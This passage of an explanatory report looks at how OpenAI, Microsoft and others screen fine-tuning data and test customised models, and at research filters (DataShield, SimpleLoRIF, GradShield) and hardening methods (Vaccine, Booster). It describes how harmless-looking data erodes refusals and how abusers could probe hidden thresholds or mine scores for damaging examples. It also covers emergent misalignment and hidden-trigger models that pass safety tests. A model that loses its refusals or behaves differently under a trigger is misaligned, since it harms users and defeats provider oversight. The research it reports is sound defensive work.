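Customers most often complain that OpenAI rejects files that its public classifier has passed. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran a whole dataset through the classifier, which flagged "hardly anything", but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The customer asked whether OpenAI used a stricter system for fine-tuning or added up risk across all the examples. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reported that OpenAI had accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for GPT-4o and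 GPT-4.1.

Removing flagged examples doesn't always get a file accepted. One customer in a thread about GPT-4o mini, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, deleted the 17 examples out of 900 that the public classifier had flagged as harmful, but OpenAI still rejected the remaining 883. Another customer found that some examples the classifier flagged had gone through fine-tuning without trouble. Customers in the thread suspected that OpenAI screened fine-tuning data with a different model from the public classifier. OpenAI's description from 2023 supports them, since the public classifier was only one of the two systems that examined a file.

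Microsoft's customers have had a similar problem, although the mismatch is easier to explain. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, cleaned a dataset with OpenAI's classifier before submitting it to Microsoft, which rejected it for violence. Microsoft bases its checks on its own content filtering, so OpenAI's classifier was the wrong tool. Cohen's cleaning program also sets a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, relying instead on the classifier's ordinary yes-or-no flags. Some customers' data may therefore be less clean than they believe.

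Many of the blocked customers work with unpleasant text for a good reason. The academic who started the long thread was training a model to classify political discourse, and the examples included crude language. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but that would have made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. The academic then tried a public research dataset of short political statements from Twitter, and OpenAI rejected that too. Someone else in the thread could not train a model on election campaign emails. Cohen's data included dialogue from films and television.

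In an older case, *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, the customer wanted a model that replies to hate speech by arguing against it. Every training example had to contain a hateful message, and OpenAI rejected the file for hate. A separate check of the responses, which are what the model learns to produce, could have revealed the purpose of this data. But such a check would not be enough in every case, because the prompt can change what a response means.

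Other customers complain that the result changed although their data did not. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an old GPT-4.1 mini job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed the OpenAI test that the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", so OpenAI seems to have been at fault. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI refused a dataset a month after they had invested in it.

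Microsoft's own support staff may not know when a rule has changed. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) asked whether the company had that month changed its threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. A Microsoft moderator answered that the policy had "likely" become stricter and referred Lin to the documentation.

Failures at the model test are more frustrating because the customer has already waited for the training. The customer in *This fine-tuned model was blocked* first trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without difficulty. A second job used the same 1,000 responses, each paired with a worse one so that the model would learn to prefer the better answer. The file passed the scan, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. The test may have found real damage that the scan could not have predicted, or it may have been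 a false alarm, since the customer saw nothing wrong with the data. The post doesn't give enough information to tell which.

In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, the customer thomas11 reports that OpenAI blocked a model for harassment after a training run priced at $500. The data was for a specialised programming language and, according to thomas11, did not contain "a single negative word". The customer later learned from OpenAI's automated support that there was no charge for the failed job. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks either. Because the providers pay for the computing time when a model fails, they have a financial reason to catch bad data early and to avoid false alarms in the model test.

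None of this evidence establishes a false positive rate. By OpenAI's count, thousands of organisations had customised hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, so a few dozen angry posts are consistent with almost any rate. Customers whose jobs succeed seldom write about it, and some of those who complain may have submitted files that the checks should block. To settle the question, the companies would have to publish how many jobs they block and how many of those decisions prove correct on review.

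### The trouble with secret thresholds

The argument for secrecy is that someone who knew exactly how much harmful content OpenAI or Microsoft tolerated could prepare a file that stayed just below the limit. Without that knowledge, an abuser has to find the limit by submitting jobs, and each attempt takes time and leaves a record on the account.

But honest customers do the same thing. Several people in the long thread split their files and submitted the pieces separately to find the examples that caused the rejection. One called trial and error the only effective method. To the provider, this looks much like an abuser probing for the limit, so repeated rejections are a less useful warning sign than they would be if honest customers knew what to fix.

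A model near a threshold can pass or fail by chance. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than five bad answers. A model that answers badly 4% of the time would still fail about one test in five, while a model that answers badly 6% of the time would pass about 44% of the time. Testing more categories also makes it more likely that a harmless model will fail. If it had a 1% chance of failing in each of 13 categories, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one about 12% of the time.

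These numbers are invented, but any test with a limited number of questions has the same problem. A customer who resubmits an unchanged job may get a different result, and without knowing the threshold or the score, they can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or by a wide margin. Retries also favour persistent abusers. A provider could ask more questions when a model's score is close to the threshold, and take earlier failures into account when a customer tries again.

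Companies can report part of the result without disclosing the thresholds. OpenAI's older error message included the category of harm and instructions to find the offending examples with the public classifier. The newer message for rejected files includes neither, although OpenAI still reports categories from the model test. Microsoft reports categories at both stages. The message Ayala received in 2025 also included the number 70 after "violence", apparently a count of flagged lines, and a heading for sample line numbers.

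Naming the category seems a good compromise, because it helps honest customers who may have no idea what the problem is and tells abusers little they don't already know about their data. Identifying individual lines would help honest customers far more, but it is riskier because an abuser could remove or rewrite the lines one at a time. A provider could identify lines only for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or let a reviewer look at the disputed lines with the customer's permission.

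In the long thread, the academic and others asked OpenAI for roughly this kind of human judgement. One person requested an exemption for a dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. Another wrote to the teams responsible for researcher access and safety, and was still waiting after a month. According to its current guidance on safety checks for live requests, OpenAI does have a special access programme for life scientists who need a less restricted version of its services. A similar programme for training data would have suited customers who build classifiers for hate or violence.

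### Limiting who may fine-tune

A provider can also decide which customers to admit before it looks at any data. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service to all customers in stages. On 7 May 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not used a customised model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

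On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and all customised versions of them. A customer who trains one of these models on the last possible day will have it for about a week. The shutdown date for customised versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family, was 23 October 2026, according to an OpenAI forum reply copied in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026). OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. For everyone else, it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1.

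Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the explanation OpenAI sent to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing a good prompt has become cheaper and faster than training a model. As a result, the company was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI did not mention safety in this explanation, and there is no good reason to infer a safety motive from it.

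Customers were less convinced that they could do without the service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money and computing time spent on a customised GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, sided with OpenAI, saying that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

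Under this timetable, someone who wants to misuse OpenAI's service has been unable since May to open a new account and upload a file. They would need access to an organisation that already had a history of fine-tuning. This filter is crude, because an old account doesn't show whether the next file is harmful, but it does make an abuser easier to trace.

Microsoft is more selective about who can fine-tune GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model it offers for fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to what it calls gated general availability, which means customers need approval. In its documentation, Microsoft describes access as invitation-only and directs interested customers to their Microsoft account team. The older and less capable o4-mini has no such restriction. Microsoft presented the change mainly as an improvement in compliance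 and service guarantees, and did not give the criteria for approval in the announcement or the documentation.

This kind of vetting makes sense for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the file check covers so little of what the model will learn. An account team can ask what the model is for and who will use it. It can also recognise an established company more easily than a classifier can recognise a harmless file. But vetting mainly helps against malicious customers, so Microsoft would still need the model test to catch damage that approved customers cause by accident.

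Other sellers have moved in the opposite direction. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, sells a fine-tuning service for open-weight models called Tinker. When the company made Tinker generally available, it ended the waitlist and announced that "everybody can use Tinker now". The models on offer included Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. A company may use a waitlist only to manage demand, not to vet customers, but removing it lets a stranger sign up and start.

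Vetting customers would protect the public less on Tinker than at Microsoft, which makes the difference easier to defend. A customer whom Microsoft turns away cannot modify GPT-5, whereas someone Thinking Machines refuses could train the same open-weight model elsewhere.

### Will customers move to open-weight models?

OpenAI's customers can replace a customised model by writing better prompts for a newer standard model, as OpenAI recommends. They can also move to Google or Amazon, which still sell fine-tuning of closed models, or switch to an open-weight model. If OpenAI is right about demand, most will choose prompting, which involves no customer training data to check.

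In remarks quoted by Sawers, Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize expects a small group of companies to train models more than ever, with their own specialists and computers, while everyone else works on the prompts and tools around a standard model. The companies in the first group have the skills to use open-weight models, and many have little need for a service like OpenAI's. This is one person's view, but it fits where several sellers are heading.

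Microsoft has added four open-weight models to its fine-tuning service: Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B. It advertises fine-tuning them as just as convenient as fine-tuning OpenAI's models. It is less clear whether Microsoft applies the same safety checks, because its descriptions of the file check and the model test concern OpenAI's models. Thinking Machines has gone further and built its business around customisation. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company released the weights of its model Inkling and offered fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time, instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

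Customers whom the checks have blocked may have the strongest reason to leave closed models. Ayala's organisation needed a classifier for violent text, and a fairly small open-weight model might do that job well enough. Such customers pose little danger wherever they train, but by leaving they lose the model test, which might have warned them about accidental damage. A false alarm can therefore make an honest customer's model less safe if it persuades the customer to train somewhere without any checks.

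Who can check a fine-tuning job depends on where the customer trains the model. A company that hosts open-weight models can scan files and test the results as OpenAI does, and could add checks that combine the data with the model's behaviour. The original developer has no part in training hosted by another company, so when a customer trains Kimi K2 Thinking on Tinker, Thinking Machines can inspect the job but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi, cannot. If the customer downloads the weights and trains them on its own computers, any safety testing is up to the customer.

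## Scoring training examples by their effect on the model

OpenAI and Microsoft scan a customer's text before training and test the model's answers afterwards, but neither check shows which examples caused a bad result. A moderation classifier labels an example by its content, so it is unlikely to flag a packing list or a maths exercise, even if training on it would make the model refuse less. Several research groups have therefore tried to score each example by how it would change the model, so that a provider can remove the worst ones and train on the rest.

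He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, did early work on this with Llama 2. They wanted to know which examples in Alpaca and Dolly, the everyday instruction sets that had weakened Qi's models, did the damage. Their main tool was the gradient. If a model takes one small training step on an example *z*, its loss on another example *z′* falls by roughly

$$\ell_{\theta}(z') - \ell_{\theta'}(z') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell_\theta(z) \cdot \nabla \ell_\theta(z')$$

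where *θ* and *θ′* are the weights before and after the step, and *η* is the step size. The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose *z* is a packing list and *z′* is a harmful request with a harmful answer. A positive product means that learning the packing list also makes the harmful answer more likely.

He and colleagues scored each Alpaca example by how similar its gradient was to those of answers to harmful requests, then subtracted its similarity to refusals of the same requests. After training on the 100 highest-scoring examples, Llama 2 7B answered 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Without the subtraction, the lowest-scoring examples did as much damage as the highest-scoring ones.

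### Why harmless data makes a model comply

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3 8B to find out whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to recognise the harm or has recognised it and complied anyway. They measured two directions in the model's activations, one between harmful and harmless requests and the other between refusing and complying. In the middle layers the two directions were almost at right angles, so a model could change a lot along one and very little along the other.

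When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless data, its activations for harmful requests moved only slightly towards those for harmless ones, but much further towards compliance. Activations for harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups. The researchers concluded that the customised model can still recognise a harmful request but is now more likely to comply.

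This fits one of Qi's suspicions, that training a model to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse, but it has been observed in only one model. A stronger test would be to push the customised model's activations back towards refusal and see whether the refusals return, as Nadaf did for emergent misalignment by blocking part of the activations during training.

### How DataShield scores an example

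DataShield, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built on this explanation, needs a small reference set. They used 100 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal. The model processes every pair, and DataShield averages its activations over the words of each response. The compliance direction at layer *l* is the difference between the two means:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{refusal}}$$

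Here *h* is the average activation of one response at that layer, and the bars mark its means over the 100 harmful answers and over the 100 refusals.

Some layers separate compliance from refusal better than others, so DataShield rates each one by

$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{B_l}{B_l + W_l}$$

where *B<sub>l</sub>* is the spread between the two groups of responses along the compliance direction, and *W<sub>l</sub>* is the spread within the groups. A value near 1 means that the groups lie far apart and each is compact. The best layer was the 14th in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 19th in Qwen2.5 7B.

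DataShield then scores each of the customer's examples at that layer:

$$s = \big(h(\text{target response}) - h(\text{model's own response})\big) \cdot v$$

The target response is the one in the customer's file, and *v* is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. The score subtracts the model's own response because an example teaches the model little if the model would already have answered that way.

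Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the mean is (5, 4) for harmful answers and (1, 1) for refusals, the difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). In one training example, the target response has activation (3, 2) and the model's own response has (2, 1). The difference is (1, 1), so the score is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. In a second example, the target response has (4, 0) and the model's own response has (1, 4). The difference is (3, −4), so the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The second example would change the model much more but wouldn't make it more compliant, so DataShield would remove the first example before the second.

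Generating the model's own response to every prompt is slow, so in practice DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would start to answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut against GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were, and found correlations above 0.9. But they correlated averages for whole datasets, some of which contained stock phrases of acceptance or refusal, so the shortcut may be less accurate at ranking two ordinary examples from the same file. With this shortcut, DataShield sorted 10,000 examples in half an hour on one graphics chip, while He's gradient method took three and a half hours.

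DataShield computes no gradients, but its score is a rough version of a gradient comparison. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) start with a formula for how much a training example would strengthen a given direction in the activations. They then leave out the curvature of the loss and a matrix that describes how a weight change made for one text carries over to another. The remaining expression has the same form as DataShield's score.

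The simplification makes scoring about eight times faster in their tests, but it can fail when the harm appears in subjects unrelated to the training data. Kowal and colleagues trained models on files that included faulty solutions to school maths problems, and then looked for malicious answers in open conversation. Gradient methods more reliably identified the examples responsible. DataShield may therefore be better at finding data that weakens refusals in general than data that causes emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated ones.

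### Results of removing a fifth of the data

Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, and trained three models with and without the highest-scoring 20%. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After, all examples | After, top 20% removed |
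|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, filtering prevented more than half of the increase, but the customised model still answered about three times as many harmful requests as the starting model. Filtering worked much less well for Llama 3 on Dolly. A provider that removed a fifth of that file would still have a model that answers 60% of these requests, and should refuse to deploy it.

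DirectHarm4 is a hard test because its designers chose the four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to do worst. On the broader set of requests from Qi's study, Llama 3.1's rate was 7.9% before fine-tuning on Alpaca, 34.5% after it and 10.3% with filtering. The choice of requests may also help explain why Vishnubhotla and colleagues found so little lasting damage from ordinary data in models of similar size.

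The best argument for scoring by effect is the comparison with a moderation classifier. Zhang and colleagues had Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, rank the Dolly examples by how unsafe they were, then trained Llama 3.1 separately on the thousand at each end. The thousand ranked safest produced a less safe model (55.25% on DirectHarm4, where lower is safer) than the thousand ranked least safe (40.75%). With DataShield's ranking, the lowest-scoring thousand gave 3.25% and the highest-scoring thousand 84.75%. Llama Guard ordered the two ends correctly for the other two models, but its safest thousand still produced rates of 51% or more.

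The comparisons with other research methods are less trustworthy. SEAL, a competing method, has almost identical results for its highest- and lowest-ranked examples, and the three rates for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly also appear as another method's results on Llama 3. These look like copying errors. If so, the starting point for the last row of the table may be wrong.

Alpaca and Dolly are also broader than most customers' files. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar activation filter on code, medical questions and maths, again removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples. The filter lowered the harmful-answer rate on DirectHarm4 by zero to six percentage points compared with removing 2,000 examples at random, and by less than one point in five of the nine cases. A customer with specialised data may therefore give up a fifth of it for very little extra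 safety. Li, Li and colleagues warn that filtering data can't fully prevent the damage, and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

### Gradients for almost a million examples

Gradient scoring used to be too slow for large files. A full gradient has one number for every trainable weight, so storing the gradients for a million examples is impractical. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues published a faster method called SimpleLoRIF. They used it to score the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training AI assistants, in one hour and one minute on eight H100 chips. At that speed, a customer's file of 10,000 examples would take less than a minute.

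They avoided most of the computation by using a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computing gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They also compressed the gradient at each layer to 64 numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Then they compared each Tulu example's gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another public collection and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. They called the rest SafeTulu.

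To test it, they trained four models on SafeTulu and on other versions of the data, then attacked each model with harmful requests that a program had altered to get past the model's refusals. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by AI judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
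| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu performed best in every comparison. The AI judge, which graded each example on its content, barely helped the three smaller models. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%", which is a relative figure. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. Against a second attack, spread over several turns of conversation, the improvement was 3 to 7 percentage points.

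These rates cannot be compared with DataShield's, because DataShield was tested on plain requests without such alterations. Reddy and colleagues also compared models trained on different versions of the data with each other, rather than with a safe model before fine-tuning. Developers use datasets like Tulu 3 to build general assistants, so the experiment is closer to a provider cleaning its own data than to a customer's fine-tuning job.

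The models remained capable after training on SafeTulu. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on school maths, compared with 68.5% after training on everything, and 31.6% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 29.3%. Some of the apparent gains had little to do with which examples were removed, though. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1% with SafeTulu, but removing a random fifth of the examples raised it to 45.2%.

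### Separating insecure code from secure code

Reddy and colleagues also tested their scores on the insecure code from Betley's experiments. They took 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful, non-coding answers from a model that had become misaligned after training on the insecure set.

The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights, only a little better than guessing, and 0.865 for Mistral Small, with 24 billion. The second figure is impressive, considering that the scores compared code with harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

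But a provider could not have used either score to stop the job, because both come from models that were already misaligned. In the same models before fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, where guessing would score 0.5. The method also needs a collection of harmful answers from the customised model. It might help a provider find the cause, but only after a test has exposed a bad model.

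The scores also depend on the model. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, so it usually ranked the secure example as more dangerous. But scores from a tiny Qwen model also improved Llama and Olmo when the problem was a general loss of refusals. A provider could probably use one small, cheap model to screen for loss of refusals, but would have less reason to trust it on emergent misalignment.

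### What the customer gives up

With a fixed 20% cut, a customer who submits 10,000 examples gets a model trained on 8,000. Published tests suggest that this often lowers performance only slightly. In experiments by Li and colleagues, scores on code, medicine and maths stayed within one percentage point of the scores after random removal. Li and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of a model trained on the full file, which is the comparison a customer would care about. Zhang and colleagues report only safety results for DataShield.

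Kowal and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They trained a model on the 5% of a public conversation dataset that an activation filter rated safest. It did as well on a test of multi-turn conversation as a model trained on the whole dataset, and was less malicious. But general conversation may be the easiest skill to learn from a small sample. Customers often pay for fine-tuning because some of their data is unusual, and an overall score can stay high even if the filter removes that data.

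In the Dolly dataset, DataShield's highest-scoring examples had longer responses and included more brainstorming and open questions, while the lowest-scoring were mostly classification and information extraction. If an insurer's file contained 9,800 short classifications of claims and 200 long answers to difficult complaints, the filter might therefore remove all 200 long answers. Even if the customised model then handled every complaint badly, its accuracy on a test with the same mix would fall by at most two percentage points.

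Customers can't easily avoid this by writing their examples differently, because the filters differ in what they treat as risky. DataShield favours short responses, whereas SimpleLoRIF removed examples that were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3. SimpleLoRIF was also more likely to remove records of failed attempts to run code, and less likely to remove algebra. Reddy and colleagues suspect that direct, immediately helpful answers do more damage than elaborate ones. They present the patterns in what the filter removed as suggestive, and nobody has yet tested whether such examples cause the damage.

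SimpleLoRIF also removed about 40% of the examples in two parts of Tulu 3 designed for safety training, which contain many refusals. This was twice the average rate, perhaps because the gradients reflected the harmful subject of the request more than the refusal. Such a filter could remove many of the refusals a customer adds to make a model safer, and it might remove the examples a company most needs to train a hate speech classifier.

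### Deciding how much to remove

The scores don't establish that 20% is the right share of examples to remove. Zhang and colleagues adopted that figure from earlier studies. In their results, it is too small for Llama 3 on Dolly and arguably too large for the same model on Alpaca, where the unfiltered data did much less harm. Removing more examples doesn't always make the model safer. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% with no removal to 30.3% with 20% removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. At 40%, the filter was probably discarding examples that supported the model's safety.

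A better rule is to filter only if training on the unfiltered data produces an unsafe model. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains on the customer's whole file and tests the result. If the model passes, GradShield removes nothing. If it fails, GradShield scores each example by whether its gradient would make the model less likely to begin a refusal, removes the examples whose scores are outliers, and trains again. It removes more examples if the new model is still unsafe and restores some if the model performs too poorly on the customer's task. If several rounds don't produce an acceptable model, the provider rejects the job.

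Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples that looked harmless but weakened refusals. Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. Filtering with Llama Guard reduced that to 53%, OpenAI's public moderation classifier to 29%, and GradShield to 1%, with no loss in summary quality. GradShield needed a second round of filtering when half the training file was openly harmful. The model still answered 25% of harmful requests after two rounds when 90% of the file was harmful, and a provider would do better to reject such a file.

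Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data. If a job with four passes fails its test, the provider needs one more pass for scoring and up to four for retraining, which roughly doubles the work. That seems reasonable if few jobs fail, but failures might not be rare if ordinary files do as much damage as Dolly did in Zhang's experiments. All the files in Hu's main tests contained bad examples researchers had added, and these may be easier to spot than the riskier part of an ordinary file.

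GradShield is also limited by its safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume is reliable. They exclude models that misbehave only in response to a hidden trigger. A model like those Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code could pass a test of refusals and so never reach the filter.

Filtering is less useful when almost the whole file is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nearly 6,000 pieces of bad careers advice. About 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced this only to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores did track how much examples contributed to misalignment, but even the low-scoring examples could misalign a model on their own.

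An ordinary content check would have been more useful for that file. WildGuard, a public moderation classifier, labelled all the bad advice as harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the gradient scores. A capable classifier can sometimes recognise bad advice that contains no violence or hate, so a provider should run one before spending money on gradients.

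### Access to every example

To score a file, the provider has to run every example, in readable form, through a model and look at the model's activations or gradients. Customers of a closed model can't do this themselves because they don't have the weights. This kind of scoring could work under Microsoft's existing arrangement, in which only a program reads the file, but not if a customer won't let even a program read the data.

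The provider would also have to decide how much to tell the customer. Someone who has paid to train on 10,000 examples has a fair claim to know which 2,000 the provider left out, and could point out the ones that matter. But an abuser could use the same scores to find the harmless-looking examples that do the most damage, as He and colleagues showed by training on their top-ranked examples. A provider could report the number and type of examples it removed, and test the customised model on those types before the customer relies on it.

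So far the evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from public datasets. A commercial provider could score the training files from past jobs whose safety results it already knows, to check whether the scores predict which customers' files make a model less safe and how many harmless files would lose data for no benefit.

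## Preparing a model for data the provider has not seen

A provider can score training examples only if a program may read the customer's file. It could instead prepare the starting model to stay safe whatever a customer trains it on. The provider would do most of this work once instead of for every job, and the protection would extend to customers who disclose nothing about their data.

### A worst case the provider can't calculate

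Call the starting weights *θ*<sub>0</sub>, the customer's dataset *D*, and the resulting customised model *T*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>, *D*). The provider has to choose *θ*<sub>0</sub> before it knows *D*, so ideally it would solve

$$\min_{\theta_0} \; \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; H\big(T(\theta_0, D)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_D\big(T(\theta_0, D)\big) \ge A_D^{*} - \varepsilon \;\; \text{for every } D \in \mathcal{D}$$

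Here *H* is the harmful-answer rate, *A<sub>D</sub>* is performance on the customer's task, and the curly *D* is the set of datasets the provider might receive. *A<sub>D</sub>*\* is performance on the same task under ordinary fine-tuning. The provider wants the starting weights that give the lowest *H* in the worst customised model, while keeping every customer's performance no more than a small amount *ε* below *A<sub>D</sub>*\*.

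No starting weights can keep a model both safe and good at the customer's task for every possible dataset. If a file contains only harmful answers, a model that performs well on the task is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method called CTRAP that gives up performance in such cases. It prepares the model so that harmful training makes it useless, to the point of repeating a word such as "error". A careless customer's model might also stop working because of some bad examples in an otherwise good file.

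Researchers usually narrow the problem by treating the customer's file as a mixture. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write it as

$$D = (1-p)\,D_B + p\,D_H$$

where *D<sub>B</sub>* is harmless task data, *D<sub>H</sub>* is harmful data, and *p* is the harmful share, which the provider doesn't know during safety training. This covers a support archive with some abuse in it. It fits less well with examples that look harmless but weaken refusals, or with the insecure code that made Betley's models misaligned on other subjects.

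Even in this narrower version, the provider can't calculate the worst case over files it has never seen, so it has to use its own harmful examples instead.

### Before, during or after the customer's training

A provider can change the safety training before a customer fine-tunes the model. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) and *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ways to do this, which Akram and colleagues later combined. None of these methods uses the customer's data, because the provider finishes the work before receiving it.

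During customer training, the provider can change how the model learns from the file. Antibody (Nguyen and colleagues) works both before and during training. During training, it runs each of the customer's examples through the model to decide how much weight to give that example, so a program has to read them all. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describe methods that train on the customer's examples in the normal way and add a safety term calculated from the provider's own data. The training program still processes the file, but neither method examines it for harm. The provider can also mix safety examples into the file, which works better if the provider knows what the customer's prompts look like.

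The provider can repair the customised model after training. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with a single safety example and without opening the customer's file.

### Vaccine and Booster

Huang and colleagues developed Vaccine after measuring what harmful fine-tuning did to Llama 2 7B. As the share of harmful examples grew, the model's activations for the provider's own safety examples moved further from where safety training had left them. They suspected that this drift was why the model stopped refusing, so they trained it to refuse even when its activations were disturbed:

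$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

The loss is measured on refusals of harmful requests, *ε* is a disturbance added to the activations at every layer, and *ρ* limits its size. Each training step takes two passes. The first finds the disturbance that increases the loss most, and the second updates the weights with that disturbance in place. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) introduced a version that saves memory by disturbing only some layers.

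In the original tests, Vaccine reduced the harmful-answer rate by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training. But drift now looks like a poor explanation for the loss of refusals. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its activations close to their original values, the harmful-answer rate rose from 12% to 59% over a period when the drift hardly changed.

Booster also uses harmful examples with harmful answers, which Vaccine does not. The provider simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the model for how much it would learn from that step:

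$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|}\right) \right]$$

The bracket contains the current loss on harmful answers minus the loss after a step of size *α* in the direction that reduces it fastest. If the difference is small, the model would learn little from a harmful example. The factor *λ* sets the weight of this difference relative to learning to refuse. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Booster's average harmful-answer rate was up to 17% lower than Vaccine's.

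In September 2026, Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster in one training step, which took about four times as much computation as ordinary safety training. After harmful fine-tuning, the hybrid produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's moderation classifier, but a model trained with Booster alone refused more often. This might mean that Vaccine mainly affects what a model writes and Booster mainly affects whether it refuses. But the study used only one training run per method and ten test requests, so Booster's refusal rate of 50%, the highest of any method, represents five refusals.

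The protection also weakens as the model is trained on more data. Nguyen and colleagues prepared Llama 2 7B with Booster and then trained it on maths files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The model answered 1.6% of harmful requests after training on 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500. Its maths accuracy rose from 13.3% to 19.9% over the same range, so a customer with more data would get a model that was better at maths but much less safe.

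### How Antibody works

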